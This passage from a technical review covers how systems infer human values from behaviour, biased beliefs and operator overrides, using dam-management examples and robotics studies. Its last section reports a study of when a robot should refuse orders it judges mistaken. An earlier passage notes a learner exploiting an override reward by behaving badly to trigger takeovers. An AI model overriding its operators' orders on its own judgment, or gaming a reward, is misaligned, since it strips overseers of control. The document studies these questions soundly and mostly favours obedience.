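Suppose the dam manager runs a simulator in which only revenue counts and the manager must judge the odds of a dry season. If the manager holds half the time at a price of 10, a stored unit must seem worth 10/0.95 = 10.53, which implies an estimated drought chance of 55 per cent. At the real dam, the manager acts as if the unit were worth 12.63. Pessimism then accounts for 0.53 of the value correction and preference for the other 2.1. This assumes that the manager has the same beliefs in both settings. It also assumes that the manager has no habit of holding,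 because the calculation would count such a habit as pessimism.

In a simulated grid, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the reward of a person with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used Reddy and colleagues' estimate of those beliefs. Estimating beliefs and reward together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first. This is what one would expect from the no-free-lunch argument.

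They also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Software inferred where each player was trying to go and chose the action that would get there at the game's actual speed. This significantly increased successful landings and reduced crashes. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The software also cut average speed by 30 per cent, which might make the game easier for anyone. The improvement is therefore only indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were right.

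Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing a type of error in advance. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An observer with the wrong model of error might conclude that the student enjoys working through the night.

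Their method trains a neural network to imitate the planner, taking a reward and a description of the environment as input and outputting a policy. If some rewards are known, the method first trains the network on those tasks, then keeps it fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards until the predicted policies match the observed ones. If no rewards are known, it starts by assuming that the person is close to optimal. Both versions assume that the person plans the same way in similar environments, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

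Learning the planner sometimes produced better reward estimates than assuming the wrong error. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy far outweighed the gain from learning the bias. The loss came from the planning networks of 2019, so better ones could change this result. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes leaving out the planner and training a model to infer the reward directly from behaviour, using tasks where the reward is known or someone can label it.

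Economists have found conditions for inferring people's beliefs when the reward is not fully known. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), An, Hu and Xiao show that beliefs can be inferred in problems with a known end if rewards and believed transition probabilities stay the same over time. For problems without an end, they require people to have correct expectations about at least one part of the state. For example, a reservoir manager might judge electricity prices correctly while misjudging the rain.

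### When an error reveals more than good judgement

A known error can even make inference easier. Suppose a stored unit will be worth either 12 or 15 to the manager next week, and the price today is 10. A perfect planner with a discount factor of 0.95 holds the unit in both cases, so an observer learns nothing from the choice. A short-sighted planner with a discount factor of 0.75 values the unit today at either 9 or 11.25, and so releases it in the first case and holds it in the second. An observer who knows the planner is short-sighted can therefore tell from a single week's choice whether the unit will be worth 12 or 15.

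In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this idea by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives random error. Changing the transition probabilities gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control, and lowering the discount factor gives short-sightedness. They simulated people with each error in 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. Then they computed the exact probability of each reward given up to 30 recorded steps.

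Every type of error except one made the reward easier to infer, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. The exception was modelled on prospect theory, in which losses count differently from gains. The most informative error was a form of optimism. Chan and colleagues found similar results in a grid and in a driving simulator, and proved that some biased behaviour can fully reveal the reward when optimal behaviour reveals nothing about it.

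The observer in these comparisons knew the type and strength of the error exactly. The result therefore concerns how much information behaviour contains, and a company that has to guess its manager's error will extract less of that information.

### The cost of a wrong model

The same study found that when the observer treated a systematic error as random, the inferred reward could be worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the initial probabilities.

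For example, suppose a company thinks that m, the extra worth of a full lake, is equally likely to be 0 or 2.63. It is actually 0, but the pessimistic manager puts the chance of a dry season at 76.3 per cent. A method that allows only for random error treats the extra holding as evidence of a preference for a full lake. After 73 holds in 100 weeks at a price of 10, it gives m = 0 a probability of about one in 40 million.

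A rough correction is better than none in this case. If the company assumes that the manager puts the chance at 65 per cent, it infers an m of 1.13, which leaves less than half the original error. Chan and colleagues also found that assuming the right type of error but the wrong strength could work better than treating the person as randomly noisy. But if the manager's beliefs were correct and m was 2.63, the same correction would introduce an error of 1.5.

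A small mistake in the model shifts the inferred reward more when a decision is nearly certain. With σ = 2, the estimated value of holding is 4.6 lower for a manager who holds in 99 per cent of weeks than for one who holds in 99.9 per cent. Near an even split, the same change of 0.9 percentage points moves the estimate by only 0.07. A few habitual slips in otherwise nearly certain decisions can therefore distort the estimate badly.

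Misjudging an operator's patience causes larger errors in the inferred value of a benefit when that benefit arrives over a longer time. Suppose a manager will pay at most 19 for a turbine overhaul that brings the same benefit every week, starting next week. The benefit must be worth 1 a week if the manager's weekly discount factor is 0.95, but only 0.39 if it is 0.98.

Temporal-difference methods take the transitions from the log, so they implicitly assume that operators expect what actually tends to happen, as Rawat and Rust point out for model-free methods in general. If half the seasons in the log are dry, Adusumilli and Eckardt's method values stored water as if the manager expected half to be dry. If a pessimistic manager holds extra water, the method attributes this to whatever the reward includes, such as a bonus for high lake levels.

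This kind of mistake also affects estimates from real markets. The survey of dynamic games describes a study that found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. Assuming these beliefs were correct made the estimated effects of competition substantially too small.

### Tennis players with a known goal

Professional tennis is a rare case where the goal seems clear and the choices are plentiful. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assume that a server wants to win the game and study whether each serve goes to the receiver's left, right or body. They estimate the chances of success from match records, then use dynamic programming to find the best serve at every score.

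The best players fell well short of what they could have achieved. According to the estimates, Rafael Nadal won 71 per cent of service games against Novak Djokovic and could have won 91.5 per cent. The higher figure holds only while the opponent does not adapt, so Anderson and colleagues advise against using the strategy.

With the reward fixed, they could ask what the players seemed to believe. The best explanation for most players was that they tried to win each point and chose almost optimally given their beliefs, but were wrong about both players' strengths and weaknesses. Planning further ahead with the same beliefs would have gained them very little. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute the players' errors mainly to false beliefs rather than to an inability to optimise.

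*Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) uses the same database to study a different choice, how much risk to take on a serve. Klaassen and Magnus had treated departures from the best level of risk as inefficiency. Dupuy assumes instead that players optimise perfectly and may enjoy winning long rallies more than winning with the serve alone. Under this assumption, 119 of 151 players prefer rallies, and the preference is statistically significant for 76 of them. Without this preference, a player's expected prize money at the 2025 US Open would be about 33,000 dollars higher.

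We cannot tell from the serving records whether players serve cautiously by mistake or because they enjoy the game more that way. Dupuy supports the second explanation with other evidence, such as players' statements that they want to enjoy the game and the roughly 90 per cent of training time that top players spend on rallies from the back of the court. But players also need rallies to win points when the opponent serves, so the training hours are weak evidence of enjoyment. As with reservoir managers, a more direct test would be to show servers how many points they lose by being cautious.

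## How can a system learn values when an operator overrides it?

Most of the records so far show operators working on their own. Sometimes a machine makes the decisions, and the operator watches and takes over when one looks wrong. A log of these overrides shows which of the machine's actions the operator rejected and which they let stand.

### What an override adds to a log

Suppose software runs the dam and follows the model value V_M. At a price of 10 it starts to release water from the half-full reservoir, and the manager steps in and holds the water. A hold in an ordinary log already implies that holding seemed better than releasing. The override also shows that holding seemed better by enough to be worth the trouble of stepping in. If that trouble is worth c to the manager, then

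0.95 [Δ(high) − Δ(low)] − 0.5 > c

With c = 0.5, the difference in the value correction must exceed 1.05, twice the 0.53 that an ordinary hold implies.

The software can also learn from decisions that the manager lets stand. At a price of 12, releasing scores 2.5 higher than holding in the model. If the manager lets the software release, the difference in Δ is at most 3.16. If the software tries holding at the same price in another week and the manager accepts that too, the difference is at least 2.11. Two weeks without an override therefore place the difference between 2.11 and 3.16. The software can also try actions that the manager would never take, which are missing from an ordinary log.

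This works only if the manager was paying attention and the company knows c, which includes any reluctance the manager has to contradict the software. If c were 2 instead of 0.5, the same two weeks would give a range of 0.53 to 4.74.

### Pushing a robot towards a better path

When someone pushes a robot arm, the usual controller lets the arm move and then returns it to its planned path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that the push contains information about how the robot should do its task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea further.

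The robot plans a path ξ_r that maximises θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the path's feature totals, such as height above the table, and θ holds the reward weights. A push moves one point on the path. The method bends the neighbouring points smoothly to match, keeps the two ends fixed, and treats the result, ξ_h, as the path the person wanted. It then updates the weights and plans again:

θ ← θ + α [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

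Losey and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that people choose corrections with softmax probabilities over whole paths, with a penalty for effort. Near the planned path, the log-likelihood of a correction is then approximately θ·[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] plus terms that do not depend on θ. The rule resembles the gradient in maximum entropy IRL, but uses the corrected path instead of the expert's record and the planned path instead of the model's average.

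Because the robot learns a reward and not just a new path, pushing it closer to one table also makes it pass closer to the next. But a push can also change things the person didn't mean to change. Suppose a person pushes a robot carrying coffee, which lowers the path's total height from 6 to 4 but accidentally raises its total tilt from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, the weight on height falls by 1 and the weight on tilt rises by 0.5, so the robot starts to favour tilting the cup. Losey and colleagues therefore also tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed most, which here is height.

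They tested the approach in simulations and in two user studies with a seven-jointed arm. Participants taught the robot the right behaviour mid-task, and preferred a robot that learned from their pushes. The update treats each push as independent of the others. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that successive corrections are connected, so learning from them one at a time loses information.

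### Labelling actions high and low

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), Peng, Mo and colleagues skip the reward and label action values directly. When a person overrides the machine, their method pulls Q towards +1 for the human's action a_h and towards −1 for the machine's rejected action a_m. TD learning with a reward of zero then spreads these labels to other states. With a table of values, the updates would be

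Q(s,a_h) ← Q(s,a_h) + α [1 − Q(s,a_h)]

Q(s,a_m) ← Q(s,a_m) + α [−1 − Q(s,a_m)]

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [γ max over b of Q(s',b) − Q(s,a)]

where the last line applies to every recorded transition. Suppose all values start at zero, α is 0.1, and the manager replaces a release from a half-full reservoir with a hold. The value of holding rises to 0.1 and the value of releasing falls to −0.1. If the software had filled the reservoir from low to half the week before, a TD update on that earlier step then raises its value to 0.0095. With more repetitions both positive values rise, but the hold does not reach +1, because its own TD update pulls it towards the discounted value of the next state. If that next value stays at zero and the two pulls are equally strong, the hold settles at about 0.5 and the earlier action slightly lower.

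A simpler method would give human actions a reward of +1 and overridden actions a reward of −1, but a TD update can't use the −1. The machine never carries out an overridden action, so the log has no next state for it. That leaves only the +1, which a learner can collect by behaving badly enough to make the human take over. When Peng and colleagues tried this method in a preliminary experiment, the learner learned nothing useful.

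Most tests of proxy value propagation used driving simulators with real people at the controls. In one test, the learner trained for 40,000 steps, and the human was in control for 37 per cent of them. The learner then completed 86 per cent of new routes by itself. The best of three other methods that learn from overrides completed 47 per cent, with more than twice as much human driving. The people's own recorded drives succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

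Switching off the TD term reduced success to 22 per cent. That result comes from a single run, but the drop is large enough to suggest that most of the overrides' benefit depends on spreading them to other states. Adding the simulator's own reward did not help.

The labels have no units, so a company could not use them to measure a value correction. Holding gets a label of +1 whether it is better than releasing by 0.1 or by 10.

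### Treating the override as a penalty

Proxy value propagation assumes that the human's action is a good one. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, start from the observation that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their method, reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, gives a reward of −1 for the machine's last action before an override and 0 for everything else. With a table of values, the update for that last action would be

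Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [−1 + γ max over b of Q(s',b) − Q(s,a)]

Suppose the software releases water from a half-full reservoir, the level drops to low, and the manager takes over. If the value of that release was −0.2 and the best value at low is −0.4, the target is −1 + 0.95 × (−0.4) = −1.38. With α = 0.1, the value of the release falls to −0.32.

Proxy value propagation would treat the same event differently. If the manager responds by holding water at the low level, that hold gets the label +1, and the TD update also gives a positive target to the earlier release that lowered the reservoir. The software would learn what to do with a low reservoir, but nothing would discourage it from emptying the reservoir again. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car should learn to avoid such situations, and copying the braking would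 not teach it to do so.

The RLIF experiments used simulated experts, who were often poor at the task themselves. These experts intervened about 95 per cent of the time when a separate value function rated their action better than the machine's by some margin, and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. The table compares RLIF with HG-DAgger, which trains the machine to copy the human's corrections. A score of 100 matches the performance of a good reference policy.

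| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 40 | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

The learner can far outperform an expert who acts badly but judges well. In these simulations, the expert's judgement came from the separate value function, and the learner did worse when Luo and colleagues made that function less accurate. In their theory, too, the learner's advantage depends on good judgement. The learner's loss is at most the smaller of the expert's own loss and the loss of the policy behind the expert's judgement, plus a term for imperfect learning. For HG-DAgger-style copying, the limit is the expert's own loss plus that term. If the expert loses 10,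 the policy behind the judgement loses 2 and the extra term is 1, the limit is 3 for the learner and 11 for HG-DAgger-style copying.

With a real person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after about 20 minutes of training. It also learned to unfold a cloth, and succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

### Robots that learn from corrections and rewards

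The most successful robot systems combine overrides with a separate reward for completing the task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL. A classifier gives a reward when camera images show that the task is complete. An operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and the other half from the robot's recent experience. The algorithm learns Q by TD updates from the classifier's reward, so the corrections show the robot what to try but don't determine what it should value.

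HIL-SERL reached 100 per cent success on every task, including plugging memory into a motherboard and assembling a car dashboard. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. Policies that imitated people averaged 49.7 per cent and took 1.8 times as long to finish a task. Tests on three tasks help show how much the corrections contributed:

| Training | Memory insertion | Dashboard assembly | Flipping an object in a pan |
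|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With 200 demonstrations but no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Copying demonstrations and corrections (HG-DAgger) | 29% | 41% | – |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Corrections added 52 percentage points on the first task, 100 on the second and none on the third. Copying a similar number of corrections worked much worse than using them in reinforcement learning, so the gain on the first two tasks needed both the corrections and reinforcement learning.

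Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses corrections to improve a much larger model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the training method, RECAP, in *π∗0.6*. Each step earns a reward of −1 and failure brings a large penalty, so the value of a state is roughly minus the number of steps left. A network learns this value from the complete recorded returns of demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and attempts with corrections.

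RECAP then uses the value network to score each action by its advantage, which is how much more progress the robot made over the next 50 steps than the network predicted. If the network predicts 300 remaining steps now and 230 after those 50, the advantage is 300 − 50 − 230 = 20. RECAP labels actions "positive" if their advantage is above a threshold, and labels all human corrections positive regardless of their advantage. The robot's model trains on all the data with these labels, and the company prompts it for positive actions when the robot is working.

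Adding this practice data more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, both for making espresso and for folding varied laundry. The data included 429 espresso attempts with corrections and 414 without, and 287 laundry attempts with corrections and 450 without. Amin and colleagues did not run these tasks without the corrections, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from them.

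The robot also improved without corrections. After two rounds of training on only its own attempts with T-shirts and shorts, it completed 50 per cent more items per hour. Amin and colleagues explain that corrections help with large mistakes but cannot refine details such as speed, partly because interrupting a robot disrupts its work. In another test, they used RECAP to train the robot to stop folding shirts with the collar facing down, and it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. In the main text, Amin and colleagues credit this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test.

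Work in 2026 has concentrated on learning more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the learned values of actions close to the ones a human chose, and compares the result with HIL-SERL on five real tasks, each starting from 20 demonstrations. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes HAPO, which uses interventions to steer large robot models away from unsatisfactory motions. The paper criticises such methods for applying reinforcement learning to the whole task instead of splitting it into stages.

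### Late, missing and mistaken overrides

A late override can penalise the wrong action. Suppose the software releases too much in August and the manager takes over in September. RLIF penalises the last September decision, which may have been sensible. If the manager would have taken over regardless of what the software did in September, every September action gets a low value, and TD learning passes that low value back to the August release. This requires enough experience to show that the September decision made no difference. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes no explicit allowance for human reaction time, but they do make the machine's actions less random, because people found jittery driving tiring to monitor.

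A learner can mistake a missing override for approval. Suppose a stored unit is equally likely to be worth 10 or 12.63 to the manager, and only a manager with the higher value would stop a release at a price of 10. If the manager checks the software in 80 per cent of weeks, one release without an override lowers the probability of the higher value from 50 to 17 per cent. If the manager checks in only 20 per cent of weeks, the probability falls only to 44 per cent. RLIF does not adjust for how often the manager checks. If the manager never checks on Sundays, RLIF does not penalise a bad Sunday release unless it leads to an override later.

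Peng and colleagues derive a limit on how many bad actions occur during training. Let κ be the chance that the machine takes a bad action and the human misses it, ε the chance that the human's own action is bad, and ψ the share of time the human is in control. The expected discounted number of bad actions is at most

(κ + εψ)/(1 − γ)

With κ = 0.02, ε = 0.05, ψ = 0.37 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 0.77, compared with 20 if every action were bad. Missed mistakes account for slightly more than half of the 0.77. The limit applies only during supervision, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the machine once it works alone.

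Mistaken corrections do the most damage when a method treats them as correct. Proxy value propagation labels a bad human action +1, and RECAP labels it positive. Peng and colleagues confirm that poor human behaviour harms learning, and suggest adding a penalty for clearly bad outcomes. HIL-SERL is better protected because its reward does not depend on the operator, so a correction that leads to failure gets a low value. But Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers in which the operator finishes the task for the robot. The learner then overvalues the situations before each takeover, because they kept leading to success.

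RLIF can work even when an operator's corrections are poor, as long as the operator's reasons for making them are sound. If a manager wrongly expects a drought and overrides releases every autumn, the software will learn to avoid those releases just as it would if the manager were right.

### When should a system obey?

All these methods let the human take control during training. A system that has learned what its operator values could refuse an order that seems to be a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when a system should refuse.

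In one model, a person orders an action at each step and a robot decides whether to carry it out. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and only the person knows the weights. The person chooses orders by a softmax rule, which makes better orders more likely but still produces some mistakes. The robot infers the weights from the orders so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

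Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which departs from an order only when it expects something better does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because obeying is always one of its options. The two do equally well only if the first robot would always obey too, which happens when the person never makes mistakes. A robot that always obeys can therefore do no better than the person giving the orders. One practical case for disobedience is a self-driving car, which should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

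The manager releases water in 26.9 per cent of weeks at a price of 10. Software that always holds the water gains 0.54 a week if those releases are slips, but loses 0.63 a week if the manager had good reasons for them. The proof assumes that the robot's model is right, and in that model every departure from the best action is a slip.

The case for obeying the operator is that the software's model is likely to be wrong. Suppose a stored unit of water is worth 9.5 today and the price is 10, so releasing is normally better by 0.5. In one week out of ten, salmon are spawning and holding the water is worth an extra 4. The manager orders a hold in those weeks and a release in the others. Software whose model includes only revenue would treat the holds as mistakes and release every time, losing 3.5 in each spawning week, while software that obeyed would lose nothing.

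Milli and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. A robot whose model left out relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, because extra features make it easier to find a reward that explains an order. It still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and it eventually learned the right weights. So it is safer to give the software a spawning calendar it may not need than to leave one out.

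Misjudging how error-prone the person is can matter less. If the robot picks the most likely weights, a wrong noise scale σ multiplies them all by the same factor, which does not change its decisions. But if a dam company fixes the weight on revenue at 1, a wrong σ changes the estimated value of water relative to money.

They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. A robot that picks the most likely weights should follow almost any first order it receives, since some set of weights usually makes that order the best. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period, then checks what share of the orders it would have followed if each had been the first. A share well below 100 per cent suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features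 were missing, and just as well when none were.

The test would not help the dam's software. With only two actions that differ in revenue, a positive or negative weight on revenue can explain any order, so the software would always pass. Requiring a positive weight would expose the spawning-week holds and the manager's real slips in the same way.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should tend to obey while their models are unreliable. How strongly they should favour obedience depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Obeying a mistaken hold loses 0.5, while disobeying a hold that protects salmon loses 3.5, so the software should refuse only if it is more than 87.5 per cent sure that the order is a mistake. Software whose model leaves out salmon could easily be that sure and still be wrong, so it should ask the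 manager for a reason before it releases the water.
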